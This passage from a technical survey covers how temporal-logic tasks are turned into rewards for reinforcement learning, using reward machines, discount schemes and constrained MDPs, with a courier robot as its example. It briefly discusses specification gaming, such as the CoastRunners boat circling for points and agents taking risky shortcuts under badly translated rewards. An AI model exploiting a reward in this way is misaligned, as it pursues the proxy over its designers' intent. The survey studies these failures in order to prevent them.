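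The first is a grid of two by two cells in which the robot can either rest or go. Going takes it to the other cell in its row with probability $p$ and to the other cell in its column with probability $1-p$. The start has a row neighbour labelled $g_0$ and a column neighbour labelled $g_1$, and the cell diagonally opposite has the label $b$. The formula is

$$(\mathsf{FG}\,g_0\vee\mathsf{FG}\,g_1)\wedge\mathsf{G}\,\neg b$$

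which asks the robot to settle in either of the neighbouring cells without ever entering $b$. This is easy. The robot goes once, rests wherever it lands, and satisfies the formula with probability 1.

The automaton has one pair for $g_0$ and another for $g_1$, and the designer must choose between them before the robot moves. Suppose she chooses $g_0$. A robot that lands in $g_1$ could satisfy the formula by staying there, but it earns a positive reward only for settling in $g_0$, so it leaves. With probability $1-p$ it returns to the start, and with probability $p$ it enters $b$ and fails. Its chance $V$ of ending up in $g_0$ satisfies $V=p+(1-p)^2V$, so $V=1/(2-p)$. The same reasoning gives $1/(1+p)$ for the $g_1$ reward. With $p=0.5$, the robot fails one time in three under either reward, even though it could always complete the task.

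The second grid world needs only one Rabin pair. Its formula, G ¬b ∧ GF g, is the courier's requirement with different letters. A safe action at the start leads to a loop in which the robot takes an accepting transition at every second step, forever. A gamble leads, with probability $p$, to a cell where the robot can take an accepting transition at every step, and otherwise the robot can no longer satisfy the formula. The average reward per step is 1/2 for the safe action and $p$ for the gamble, so the gamble earns more whenever $p>1/2$. The set $B$ is empty, so the designer has no penalty to increase. Raising the discount factor doesn't help either, because for discount factors close to 1 the best policy also has the highest average reward.

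That makes this example worse than the courier example, where a discount factor above $1-q$ solves the problem. The courier on the short route runs the same risk on every trip, so its average reward over an infinite run is 0. In the grid world, the robot takes the risk only once, and if it gets through, it earns reward at the higher rate forever.

### A sink behind every accepting transition

Hahn and colleagues fixed both faults by replacing the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, in which the agent decides when to jump into the deterministic part. In the two-by-two grid, the robot can move and see where it has landed before committing to $g_0$ or $g_1$.

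They also change the MDP by adding a sink, a state that the agent never leaves. They choose a number $\zeta$ between 0 and 1, and each accepting transition now leads to the sink with probability $1-\zeta$ and continues as before with probability $\zeta$. The agent's only aim is to reach the sink. If it keeps taking accepting transitions forever, it will reach the sink with probability 1, however long the gaps between them. It can reach the sink only once, so taking accepting transitions more often brings no extra reward, and the agent no longer has a reason to take the gamble in the second grid world.

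On the courier's long route, the robot reaches the sink with probability 1 for every $\zeta$. On the short route, each trip ends in a fall with probability $q$, and each delivery sends the robot to the sink with probability $1-\zeta$. The probability of reaching the sink is therefore

$$\frac{(1-q)(1-\zeta)}{1-(1-q)\zeta}$$

With $q=0.01$ this is 0.908 for $\zeta=0.9$, 0.497 for $\zeta=0.99$ and 0.090 for $\zeta=0.999$, although the true satisfaction probability is 0. The estimate is always too high for a policy that makes some progress before it fails, because the robot may reach the sink before it reaches the bottom of the stairs. Hahn and colleagues bound the error by $(1-\zeta)f$, where $f$ is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its final set of states. On the short route the robot makes 99 deliveries on average before it falls, so for $\zeta=0.999$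 the bound is 0.099, close to the actual error of 0.090.

The main theorem follows from this bound. For every MDP and formula there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every $\zeta$ above it, a policy with the highest probability of reaching the sink also has the highest satisfaction probability. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, as in the courier example, any $\zeta$ works. Otherwise $\zeta$ can be too low. Suppose the corridor door had a 20% chance of locking the robot in for good the first time it passed, and no chance after that. The best satisfaction probability would be 0.8. With $\zeta=0.9$ the short route would have the highest score, 0.908, but with $\zeta=0.99$ it would score 0.497 and no longer be the best.

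The threshold depends on $f$ and on the gap between the best policy and the next best, and both depend on the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues call this the main drawback of the method, since nobody can choose $\zeta$ correctly without knowing those probabilities. They report that in practice people set $\zeta$ to some large default value.

Even where every $\zeta$ is correct in theory, a learner has to tell the scores apart. Hahn and colleagues tested this on a model called "deferred", which offers a single choice between two chains of states. The first chain has accepting transitions throughout but leads to a part of the MDP without any, so its satisfaction probability is 0. The second has none but leads to a part where they recur forever, so its satisfaction probability is 1. They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of $\zeta$ and averaged five runs.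 At low values, the agent nearly always reached the sink from the first chain before the chain ended, so the learned scores for both chains were about equal. In that case their software mixes the two actions evenly, and a model checker gave the resulting policy a satisfaction probability of 0.5. This probability jumped to 1 once $\zeta$ was high enough for the learner to distinguish the chains. The learned score of the first chain reached its true value of 0 only at $\zeta=0.9999$.

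A high $\zeta$ delays the reward. At $\zeta=0.9999$, the agent needs 10,000 accepting transitions on average to reach the sink and receive a reward. The courier example has the same trade-off. If the robot fell once in a million trips, the short route would score 0.9999 at $\zeta=0.99$, and the learner would have to distinguish that from a score of 1.

### Two discount factors

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) avoids the sink and spreads the reward over the run. In an accepting state, the agent receives a reward of $1-\gamma_B$ and the discount factor is $\gamma_B$. In every other state, it receives no reward and the discount factor is $\gamma$, which is much closer to 1 than $\gamma_B$ is.

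To see why this works, set $\gamma=1$ for a moment. An agent that visits accepting states forever then earns

$$(1-\gamma_B)(1+\gamma_B+\gamma_B^2+\dots)=1$$

no matter how much time passes between visits, and an agent that visits them $b$ times and then stops earns $1-\gamma_B^b$. With $\gamma$ below 1, waiting costs a little. Bozkurt and colleagues let both factors approach 1 in such a way that $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma_B)$ approaches 0, so that the cost of waiting vanishes faster than the reward for a visit. They prove that the return of every policy then approaches its satisfaction probability, and that beyond some threshold for $\gamma$ the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability.

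Their experiments used $\gamma_B=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.99999$. If we treat (W, ok) as the courier's accepting state, these discount factors give the long route 0.998 and the short route 0.497, almost the same as the sink with $\zeta=0.99$. The results nearly match because multiplying all later rewards by $\gamma_B$ has the same effect on the expected return as ending the run with probability $1-\gamma_B$.

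The threshold in the courier example is unchanged, though. The long route still takes one more step than the short one, which multiplies its value by another factor of $\gamma$, so it scores higher only if $\gamma>1-q$. With the chosen values, it does so as long as the robot falls more than once in 100,000 trips. If the robot fell once in a million, the short route would score 0.9989 and the long route 0.9980. In one of the two case studies by Bozkurt and colleagues, a robot in a grid world could take a short way to its goal with a 20% risk of entering a forbidden cell, or a longer way with no risk. After 100,000 episodes it had learned to take the longer way. A 20% risk is far above the threshold, so the result provides little evidence about rare dangers.

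It is tempting to set $\gamma=1$ and remove the cost of waiting altogether. Xuan and colleagues list several later papers that allow this, and show that it creates a new problem. Q-learning and related methods look for values that satisfy the Bellman equation, which states that the value of a state equals its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Xuan and colleagues use an MDP with three states. From the start, one action leads to an accepting state and another to a non-accepting state, and the agent stays forever in whichever it reaches. With $\gamma=1$ the equations are

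$$V_{\text{acc}}=1-\gamma_B+\gamma_BV_{\text{acc}},\qquad V_{\text{non}}=V_{\text{non}}$$

The first equation has only the solution 1, but any number satisfies the second. The learner could therefore settle on $V_{\text{non}}=2$, which would make the wrong action look better.

In the courier example, the state at the bottom of the stairs has an equation of this kind. If the designer starts every entry of the Q-table at 1, perhaps to encourage exploration, no update will change the entry for the stairwell, and the two routes will look equally good. Bozkurt and colleagues had already warned of this and required $\gamma<1$, which makes the solution unique. Xuan and colleagues prove that $\gamma=1$ is also safe if the values are 0 wherever the agent can no longer reach an accepting state. The designer can arrange this for the full courier requirement, because the automaton state "trap" marks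 the fall. The automaton for GF w alone has no such state, so the designer would need to know from the environment that the agent never leaves the stairwell.

### Average rewards

When discounting causes the problem, a designer can instead maximise the long-run average reward per step. With a reward of 1 per delivery, the courier averages 1/3 on the long route and 0 on the short one, for every $q$ above 0. Alur and colleagues show that for "reach the goal" and "never leave the safe states", the average reward can equal the probability of satisfying the specification. For "reach the goal", a reward of 1 at every step from the moment the agent arrives is enough.

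Recurrence is harder to translate. Alur and colleagues also prove that no finite machine that reads only the labels and gives average rewards can translate GF $b$ correctly for every MDP. Such a machine has to give a higher average reward to a run in which $b$ holds at every step than to one in which it never holds. If $b$ recurs only at very long intervals, the average is close to that of a run without any $b$. One can then build an MDP in which the agent chooses between a rare $b$ for certain and a constant $b$ with probability slightly below 1. The uncertain option has the higher expected reward, even though the certain one is more likely to satisfy the formula. This is the same gamble as in the second grid world, but here no choice of rewards can avoid it. They left open whether a machine could succeed if it also read the states and actions of the MDP.

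Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that every ω-regular requirement can be turned into a long-run average reward. These are the requirements that a Rabin automaton can express, and they include every LTL formula. The paper first shows that the reward must depend on earlier steps as well as the current one. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once and can otherwise drive round the same loop forever. One visit does not change the long-run average, so a reward that depends only on the current step gives the same average to a car that stops once and to one that never stops.

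Their construction is easiest to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. She looks for end components of the product in which the agent can satisfy the formula by using a fixed action in each state. The agent then earns 1 for every step in such a component, whether or not the step is accepting. If it ever takes a different action there, it earns nothing from then on. The courier starts inside such a component, so it earns 1 per step until it first takes the short route. The long route therefore averages 1 per step and the short route 0. In the second grid world, the safe action now correctly earns 1 and the gamble only $p$.

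To define this reward, the designer has to solve much of the agent's problem in advance. In the courier example, the designer worked out from the graph that the agent should take the long route, and the reward amounts to an instruction to take it. In larger problems, the agent still has to learn how to maximize its probability of reaching a good component.

When the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the reward machine must record every transition the agent has made and compute the components from that record. If a courier has taken the short route 50 times without falling, the route looks perfectly safe in the record, and the courier may be earning the full reward. When it falls, the new transition enters the record, and the component and its reward disappear. Over an infinite run the average reward is correct, because the agent eventually sees every transition that matters.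 But the machine needs a separate state for every possible record. The courier's reachable product has only seven transitions, yet they allow $2^7=128$ records. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the size is exponential, and they assume finitely many states and actions and an agent that observes the state fully.

They also give a learning algorithm. In round $k$ it solves a discounted problem with $\gamma=1-1/k$, to within an error of $1/k$ and with a failure probability of at most $1/k^2$. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on every policy it produces is optimal. This showed that an agent can learn optimal policies for LTL in the limit without knowing the probabilities in advance, which settled another question that Alur and colleagues had raised. But the designer can't tell when that round has come. With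 the simple payment per delivery, the courier's discount factor passes $1-q$ after round 100 if $q=0.01$, and after round 1,000,000 if $q=10^{-6}$.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025; published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in March 2026) obtains a much smaller reward machine by making stronger assumptions. The MDP must be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The formula must express absolute liveness, meaning that a trace that satisfies it still does after any finite prefix is added. GF w meets this condition, but G ¬x does not, because the prefix could contain a fall. The courier's MDP isn't communicating either, because the robot can't get out of the stairwell. If the building's staff carried the robot back, the MDP would qualify, but the designer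 would still have to give up the ban on falling.

These assumptions remove the conflict between rate and probability. In a communicating MDP, the best satisfaction probability of an absolute liveness formula is either 0 or 1, so there is no tempting gamble, and a payment of 1 per accepting transition is sound. What remains is a difficulty with learning. Kazemi and colleagues use differential Q-learning, which replaces the discount factor with a running estimate $\bar r$ of the average reward:

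$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl[r-\bar r+\max_bQ(s',b)-Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

The method converges only if the product is communicating, and an automaton can make it non-communicating. For "eventually always $a$, or eventually always not $a$", the agent has to choose one half of the formula and can't switch later. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that returns the automaton to its start state, with a penalty. These resets are harmless for absolute liveness formulas because whatever happened before the last reset doesn't affect whether the formula is satisfied.

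The penalty for resetting has to be high enough that constant resetting is never worthwhile, and the level needed again depends on the unknown MDP. In their experiments, a penalty of 1 was enough for eight of the ten models, one needed 2, and another, named "adverse", needed 150. They tuned these values by hand.

Kazemi and colleagues' method lets the agent learn in one unbroken run. They compared it with Hahn and colleagues' method, which uses a sink, and Bozkurt and colleagues' method, which uses two discount factors. In the first comparison, they never returned the agent to its starting position. They drew 200 random settings for each method and model and trained for 10 million steps with each setting. For many of the models, no setting of either older method produced a successful policy, while for every model some settings of the new method reached a satisfaction probability of 1. When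 they allowed the older methods to restart, the advantage mostly disappeared. On one small grid, the new method took 1 second, compared with 20 for the sink method and 10 for the method with two discount factors, but on the model "doublegrid" it took 16 seconds, compared with about 3 for each of the others.

### A formula first, a reward second

Designers often want an agent to satisfy a formula and also save energy or time. Kazemi and colleagues treat this as a lexicographic objective, which ranks policies first by their probability of satisfying the formula and uses an ordinary average reward only to choose among the best.

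Since a recurrence formula sets no limit on the time between visits, the second objective can reward the agent for delaying them. Take two states, one labelled $a$ and one not, with the formula GF a and a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays in the unlabelled state. A policy that repeatedly stays there for $k$ steps and then visits $a$ satisfies the formula and has an average reward of $k/(k+2)$, which is 0.9 for $k=18$ and 0.99 for $k=198$. An agent that keeps increasing $k$ has a long-run average of 1 and still satisfies the formula. Similarly, a courier that could save power by waiting at the depot would deliver less and less often.

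A policy with ever longer waits needs unlimited memory, so Kazemi and colleagues aim for a finite-memory policy that comes close to the best possible average reward. Their reward machine normally gives the agent the ordinary reward. At each step, with a small probability $\beta$, it switches to a second mode in which the agent receives a penalty at every step until it takes an accepting transition. The smaller $\beta$ is, the closer the agent gets to the best possible average. In all seven of their test models, the learned policy satisfied the formula with probability 1, and in the two-state example it earned 0.999 out of a possible 1.

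### Finding a bad translation

During training, an agent that learns from a bad translation of the formula looks the same as a successful learner. With $\gamma=0.9$, the courier's return climbs towards 4.50 and stays there. Finding the error requires checking the policy against the formula rather than the reward.

Hahn and colleagues do this on small MDPs whose transition probabilities they know. Their software, Mungojerrie, lets the learner sample transitions but hides the probabilities. After training, a model checker that has access to the probabilities computes the exact probability that the learned policy satisfies the specification, and the highest probability that any policy could achieve. The designer needs both numbers to judge the policy. On a small frozen-lake model, where the agent may slip into a hole, the best possible value is 0.823, so a policy that scores 0.823 is optimal.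 The courier trained with $\gamma=0.9$ would score 0, while the best possible value is 1.

A low score may come from too little training rather than from the translation. Because the MDP is known, the designer can tell which by computing the highest-return policy exactly instead of learning it, then scoring that policy. If it also scores low, the problem is in the reward. In the "deferred" model, the exact optimum was correct for every $\zeta$, so the score of 0.5 came from the learning.

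A good score shows only that the translation works for the probabilities in that model. By the theorem of Alur and colleagues, any discounted reward can fail under other probabilities. Suppose a designer tests the simple payment per delivery with $\gamma=0.985$ in a model where the robot falls on 2% of its trips. The policy takes the long route and scores 1. If she lowers the risk to 1% and changes nothing else, the policy takes the short route and scores 0. She should repeat the test with risks as low as the lowest she expects in the real building.

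## Writing the task as a reward machine

The schemes in the last section begin with a formula and derive rewards from it. A designer can also design the automaton directly and choose the reward for each transition. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced automata of this kind, called reward machines, in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), a longer paper by the same group, motivates the approach by noting that somebody has to program the reward anyway, yet learning algorithms usually treat it as a black box. An agent with access to the program can use its structure to learn faster.

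### A machine for the courier

Suppose the parcels lie on a shelf, K, one step from the depot, and the robot must fetch one before it goes to the customer. The action "fetch" leads from D to K, and "back" leads from K to D. The proposition $p$ is true at the shelf. Because the robot may arrive without a parcel, $w$ now means only that it is at the customer, while $x$ still means "fallen". The task ends after one delivery.

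A reward machine has a finite set $U$ of machine states, a start state $u_0$, a set $F$ of terminal states and two functions. If the machine is in state $u$ and $\sigma$ is the set of true propositions, the transition function $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$ gives the next machine state and the reward function $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$ gives a numerical reward. This version is a "simple" reward machine. In the general version, each machine state supplies a reward function over environment states and actions, so the designer can, for example, also penalize a robot for using too much force.

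| Machine state | Set read | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | contains x | end | 0 |
| empty | contains p | loaded | 0 |
| empty | contains neither | empty | 0 |
| loaded | contains x | end | 0 |
| loaded | contains w | end | 1 |
| loaded | contains neither | loaded | 0 |

At each step, the machine reads the label of the state the robot has just entered. If the robot fetches a parcel, comes back and takes the long route, the machine reads {p}, ∅, ∅, {w} and outputs rewards of 0, 0, 0, 1.

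### Why the reward becomes Markovian

The environment state D doesn't record whether the robot has a parcel. Taking the short route from D earns 0.99 on average with a parcel and nothing without one, so no reward function over environment states and actions describes this task.

Each state of the product MDP is a pair $(s,u)$ of environment state and machine state. Under action $a$, the pair changes to $(s',u')$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$ if $u'=\delta_u(u,L(s'))$, and 0 otherwise. The reward is $\delta_r(u,L(s'))$. Neither the transition probability nor the reward depends on anything before the current pair, so Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem applies.

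A reward machine's memory is finite. One machine state is enough for any ordinary reward, and about twenty are enough to count twenty deliveries. But no reward machine can check that a robot returned exactly as many trolleys as it borrowed if the robot can borrow any number of them.

### One real step, many updates

Plain Q-learning on the pairs ignores the machine's structure. Toro Icarte and colleagues exploit it with a method they call counterfactual experiences for reward machines. Suppose the courier takes the short route without a parcel and reaches the customer. The method then does the following:

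1. It records the real step, from D to W by "short", and its label {w}.
2. For every machine state, it looks up what the machine would have done with that label. From "empty" it would have stayed in "empty" and paid 0. From "loaded" it would have moved to "end" and paid 1.
3. It makes one Q-learning update for each of these cases.

If all entries start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, the entry for taking the short route with a parcel rises to 0.5, although the robot has never carried one. When the robot first picks up a parcel, the entries already contain some information about where to take it.

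The invented steps are valid because the machine state does not affect the environment's transitions. They therefore occur with the right probabilities, and the method converges to an optimal policy under the usual condition that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. If a loaded robot fell more often than an empty one, the updates would be wrong unless the designer included the load in the environment state.

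The 2018 version, called QRM, keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state. It is identical to the later method when Q-values are stored in tables. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while the later method trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input.

### Shaping rewards automatically

The courier receives no reward until it delivers, which makes learning slow. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the function $\Phi$. Designers usually have to invent $\Phi$, but Toro Icarte and colleagues compute it from the machine. They calculate the value of each machine state as if the agent could choose which set of propositions the machine reads next, and set $\Phi$ to the negative of this value. With $\gamma=0.9$, the state values are 1 for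 "loaded", 0.9 for "empty" and 0 for "end".

The courier then receives an extra 0.09 for each step it stays in "empty", 0.1 for each step it stays in "loaded", and nothing for the step on which it picks up the parcel. It also receives an extra 0.9 when the machine moves from "empty" to "end", or 1.0 when it moves there from "loaded", even after a fall. These extras give the courier no incentive to fall, because their discounted sum is 0.9 on every run. A courier that falls on its first step gets 0.9 at once, one that idles forever gets $0.09/(1-0.9)=0.9$, and one that delivers gets 0.9 on top of its real reward.

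### Options and their short sight

The third method divides the task into options, small policies that are each trained to cause one transition of the machine. The courier would have one option for going from "empty" to "loaded" and another for going from "loaded" to "end". An option receives a bonus for causing its own transition, and the designer can add a penalty for causing a different one. All options learn from every step. A higher-level policy learns which option to start next.

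This method can settle on a suboptimal policy, even with tabular learning and unlimited experience, because each option is trained to finish as quickly as possible, regardless of what comes afterwards. Suppose one shelf is two steps from the robot and six from the customer, and another is three steps from the robot and two from the customer. The fetching option goes to the shelf nearer the robot, so the whole trip takes eight steps instead of five. The higher-level policy can't correct this because it chooses only which transition to attempt, not how the option makes it.

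### What the experiments found

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods with plain learning on the pairs. They ran 60 trials with $\gamma=0.9$ in an office grid world with four tasks, such as bringing coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. Learning with counterfactual experience quickly reached optimal performance. Learning with options was faster at first but ended with worse policies. The methods ranked the same in a Minecraft-like grid with ten crafting tasks, but the plain method was further behind. Shaping helped plain learning and counterfactual experience in both grids, but not in the domains with continuous states.

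The short-sightedness of options is clearest in a task where a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points. With counterfactual experience, the robot completed about nine laps because it learned to brake before the turning point. With options, it ran at full speed until it reached the point, overshot, and completed about six. With the plain method, it did no better than a random policy even after 30 million steps. In a second task, the robot only had to run straight to a distant point, so reaching each marker as fast as possible was nearly the best plan. Options did best there, and counterfactual experience was unreliable.

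The gain in experience costs computing time, since the agent makes many updates per step. These are the average running times.

| Domain | Plain method | Counterfactual experience | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Moving coloured balls, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
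| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

Later experiments use richer environments. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to mine a diamond in a 3D world, where it first had to gather wood, stone and iron. The agent consistently completed the sequence when trained with a reward machine, but the same learning algorithm made minimal progress when the only reward was for the diamond.

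*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, to determine from camera images which propositions are true. The reward machine then tracks progress through the task. This method had a success rate of 0.87 when a simulated robot arm had to put a cube in a drawer. Training with rewards from a vision-language model that judged the whole task at once had a success rate of at most 0.06. The comparison somewhat favours the reward machine, because experts wrote the machines used in training, while the other methods received only the command in English.

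### How reward machines differ from temporal logic

A reward machine specifies rewards directly, and the usual score for a run is their discounted sum. This gives the designer more freedom than an LTL formula, which specifies only which runs are acceptable and needs a translation to produce rewards. For example, she can assign a reward of 1 for a parcel and 3 for an urgent one, which no LTL formula can express. Researchers have also written translators from several formal languages into reward machines, so that the same learning methods work for all of them.

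But a reward machine still has the problem with discounting. The courier's expected return is $0.99\gamma^2$ on the short route and $\gamma^3$ on the long route. With $\gamma=0.9$ these are 0.80 and 0.73, so the robot takes the stairwell. The threshold is again $\gamma=1-q$. The designer could add a penalty to the transition for a fall, but it would have to exceed 9 if the robot falls on 1% of its trips, and 99 if it falls on 0.1%. An inspector can easily read the machine's table but still can't tell from it which route the robot will take.

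*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2023) describes a reward machine that favours the same kind of gamble as the second grid world, so a higher discount factor doesn't help here either. A robot patrols four rooms, A, B, C and D, at the corners of an office. An electrical wire dangles between A and B. The robot can reach B through D and C and then retrace its steps, or it can try to repair the wire, which destroys the robot with probability 1/5 but otherwise permanently opens the direct route between A and B. The machine gives a reward for each completed round. If the four legs are equally long and the repair takes no time, a safe round has six legs and a short one has four. Repairing the wire then yields on average $0.8\times\tfrac14=0.2$ rounds per leg, against $\tfrac16\approx0.17$ for the safe route, and it has the higher discounted return for every discount factor.

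To fix this, they mark some transitions of the reward machine as accepting, as in a Büchi automaton. The resulting omega-regular reward machine has a lexicographic objective, which first maximizes the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often and then maximizes the discounted reward. The patrolling robot then leaves the wire alone. Rewards can still express preferences, such as collecting the mail before the coffee so that the coffee stays hot.

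Hahn and colleagues suggest the same approach for CoastRunners. The agent would still earn points for hitting targets, but it would be required to finish the race eventually. The boat would therefore have to leave the lagoon at some time, though the requirement sets no deadline. As a result, a best policy may not exist. If circling earns enough points, leaving one lap later always earns slightly more, but never leaving violates the requirement. The learning algorithm therefore aims for a policy whose value is within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value.

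Neither kind of machine helps when the designer forgets a requirement. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines in general don't prevent harmful side effects or unintended ways of earning reward, though the machines may make it easier to specify tasks that extend over time.

### Learning the machine from traces

If nobody has written down the rules behind the environment's rewards, the agent can try to reconstruct the reward machine. It uses a constraint solver to find the smallest machine that would have produced exactly the rewards it has seen. Suppose a courier robot starts with a one-state machine that never gives a reward. The robot happens to fetch a parcel from the shelf and deliver it, and receives 1, which contradicts the machine. A one-state machine that gives 1 at the customer explains this run, but not another in which the robot arrives empty-handed and receives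 nothing. The smallest machine that fits both runs must record whether the robot has picked up the parcel. The agent keeps learning its policy with the current machine and replaces the machine whenever a run contradicts it.

This procedure fails when rewards are noisy. Suppose customers tip, so that the reward for a delivery varies between 0.9 and 1.1. Two runs with the same trace may then have rewards of 0.94 and 1.07, and no reward machine can produce both. If the traces differ in an irrelevant way, such as an extra step in the depot, the solver may add machine states to account for the difference in reward, and the machine grows with every run.

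*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, lets each transition give a random reward from a bounded distribution. A run now contradicts the machine only if some reward lies further than $\varepsilon_c$ from the mean of its transition. The agent must be given $\varepsilon_c$, half the width of the widest distribution (0.1 for the tips), in advance. It needs to learn only the means correctly, because two machines with the same means have the same optimal policy.

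The method also assumes that the noise in one reward can't hide another. Corazza and colleagues give a case that violates this, in which one transition gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.2 and another between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon_c$ at 0.5, a single transition with mean 0.5 would explain both, although the true means are 0.15 and 0.5. Where the assumption holds, the agent converges to an optimal policy in the limit, but as with Q-learning, there is no guarantee after a given number of runs. The learned machine also reproduces whatever reward the environment gives, so in CoastRunners it would describe the wrong reward, though in a readable form.

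In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer a reward machine without rewards or labels. They know how the environment works and observe another agent that already performs the task well. They look for cases where that agent behaves differently in the same state. For example, a courier at the depot goes to the shelf if it has just started, but to the customer if it has already been to the shelf. The two histories must therefore have led to different machine states. Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint, and a solver searches for a transition function and a labelling function that satisfy all the constraints.

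Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ are enough, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of machine states. For the courier, with five environment states and at most three machine states, this is 45 steps. Since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, the active version of the method obtains extensions of particular histories as needed. The resulting machine explains the observed behaviour, including any bad habits of the observed agent, but several machines may do so equally well. They tested the method only on grid worlds.

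### Machines with real-time conditions

Two papers from 2026 combine reward machines with signal temporal logic, the logic of measured quantities and time limits. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) write the machine by hand and use formulas as the events that trigger its transitions. One transition might fire when the robot has stayed more than half a metre from the stairwell for the last ten seconds. During a run, a formula's robustness score may still depend on what happens next, so their software computes lower and upper bounds on the score, and the designer sets a threshold on either. A formula can also describe being stuck, so that the machine can end the episode when the agent is. Several machines can run side by side, with a weighted sum of their outputs as the reward. The designer has to choose the weights,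 which brings back some of the guesswork of ordinary reward design.

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) instead generates the machine from the formula. This is difficult because the agent may have to remember several things at once. If every parcel must arrive within ten minutes of its collection, a robot carrying several parcels needs more than one timer. Earlier methods let the agent see every state as far back as the formula requires, which becomes unmanageable for long time limits. Bozkurt and colleagues translate the formula into an automaton that can follow several branches at once, each with its own clock reading. The agent sees the open branches and their clock readings, which makes the reward Markovian.

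They state that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. This guarantee does not cover a policy with a slightly lower return, so it covers no policy in an environment where even the best one sometimes fails. They avoid maximising the average robustness score because a policy could raise the average with a few excellent runs while often violating the formula. In simulations, their agents satisfied long-horizon formulas more often than agents trained on robustness scores.

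### Machines written by language models

Reward machines are short and structured, so it is natural to have a language model write them. In the system of Creus Castanyer and colleagues, one model writes the machine, the code for the labelling function and an English instruction for each machine state. A second model criticises the draft over several rounds, and a person may approve or correct it. GPT-4o wrote the machines for most of their experiments, including the diamond task.

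They judged correctness in two ways. First, they had open models of different sizes write machines for 1,000 grid-world tasks, and another language model scored the results. Larger models did clearly better, and one model wrote valid machines more reliably than it wrote correct labelling code. Using a language model as judge takes little effort, but it may misread a task in the same way as the model that wrote the machine. Second, they trained agents with the machines, and the agents succeeded. This evidence is more convincing because the test environments have their own rewards for success, independent of the machine. A designer with a new task often has no such test, which is why she wanted a specification.

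Parac and colleagues used a stricter test, which counted a machine as correct only if it was trace-equivalent to an expert's reference machine, meaning that the two behave identically on every possible trace. The expert wrote a reference machine for each of twelve tasks, and a language model generated ten machines per task from an English description. The model succeeded in 114 of 120 attempts, and the other six machines were malformed. When the model received the expert's propositions instead of choosing its own, it succeeded in all 120.

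Testing for trace-equivalence doesn't allow lenient grading, and malformed machines are the easiest failures to catch. But the commands, such as "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle," were already close to machines. The test also requires a correct machine for comparison, and a designer who has one doesn't need the model. Without a reference, someone still has to read the machine and decide whether it describes the intended task. A six-row table is easier to check than a neural network, though the labelling code needs the same scrutiny.

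## Setting limits with constrained Markov decision processes

A designer who wants the courier to avoid the stairwell can subtract a penalty for each fall. As with the reward machine in the last section, though, the right penalty depends on a risk she doesn't know. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), she leaves the reward unchanged and sets a separate limit on falls.

### Costs and budgets

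Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, take their definition from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A CMDP is an MDP with additional cost functions $C_1,\dots,C_m$ and limits $d_1,\dots,d_m$. Each cost function assigns a number to every transition, just as the reward does. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ its expected discounted cost. The problem is then

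$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

A policy that meets all the limits is feasible.

For the courier, let each delivery earn a reward of 1 and each fall incur a cost of 1, with $\gamma=0.9$. The short route then has a value of $0.99/(1-0.99\times0.81)=4.997$ and an expected cost of $0.01/(1-0.99\times0.81)=0.0505$. The long route has a value of $0.9/(1-0.729)=3.321$ and no cost. (Both values are higher than those in the earlier table for $\gamma=0.9$ because the robot now receives its reward on arrival, one step sooner.)

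Suppose the designer sets a budget of 0.02. Always taking the short route would exceed it, and always taking the long route would leave it unused. The optimal policy is to choose at random at the depot on every trip, taking the short route with probability 0.473. It uses the whole budget and has a value of 3.985.

### The linear program

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, she can compute this policy without any trial and error. Instead of searching over policies directly, she works out how often the robot should use each action. The occupancy measure of a policy is

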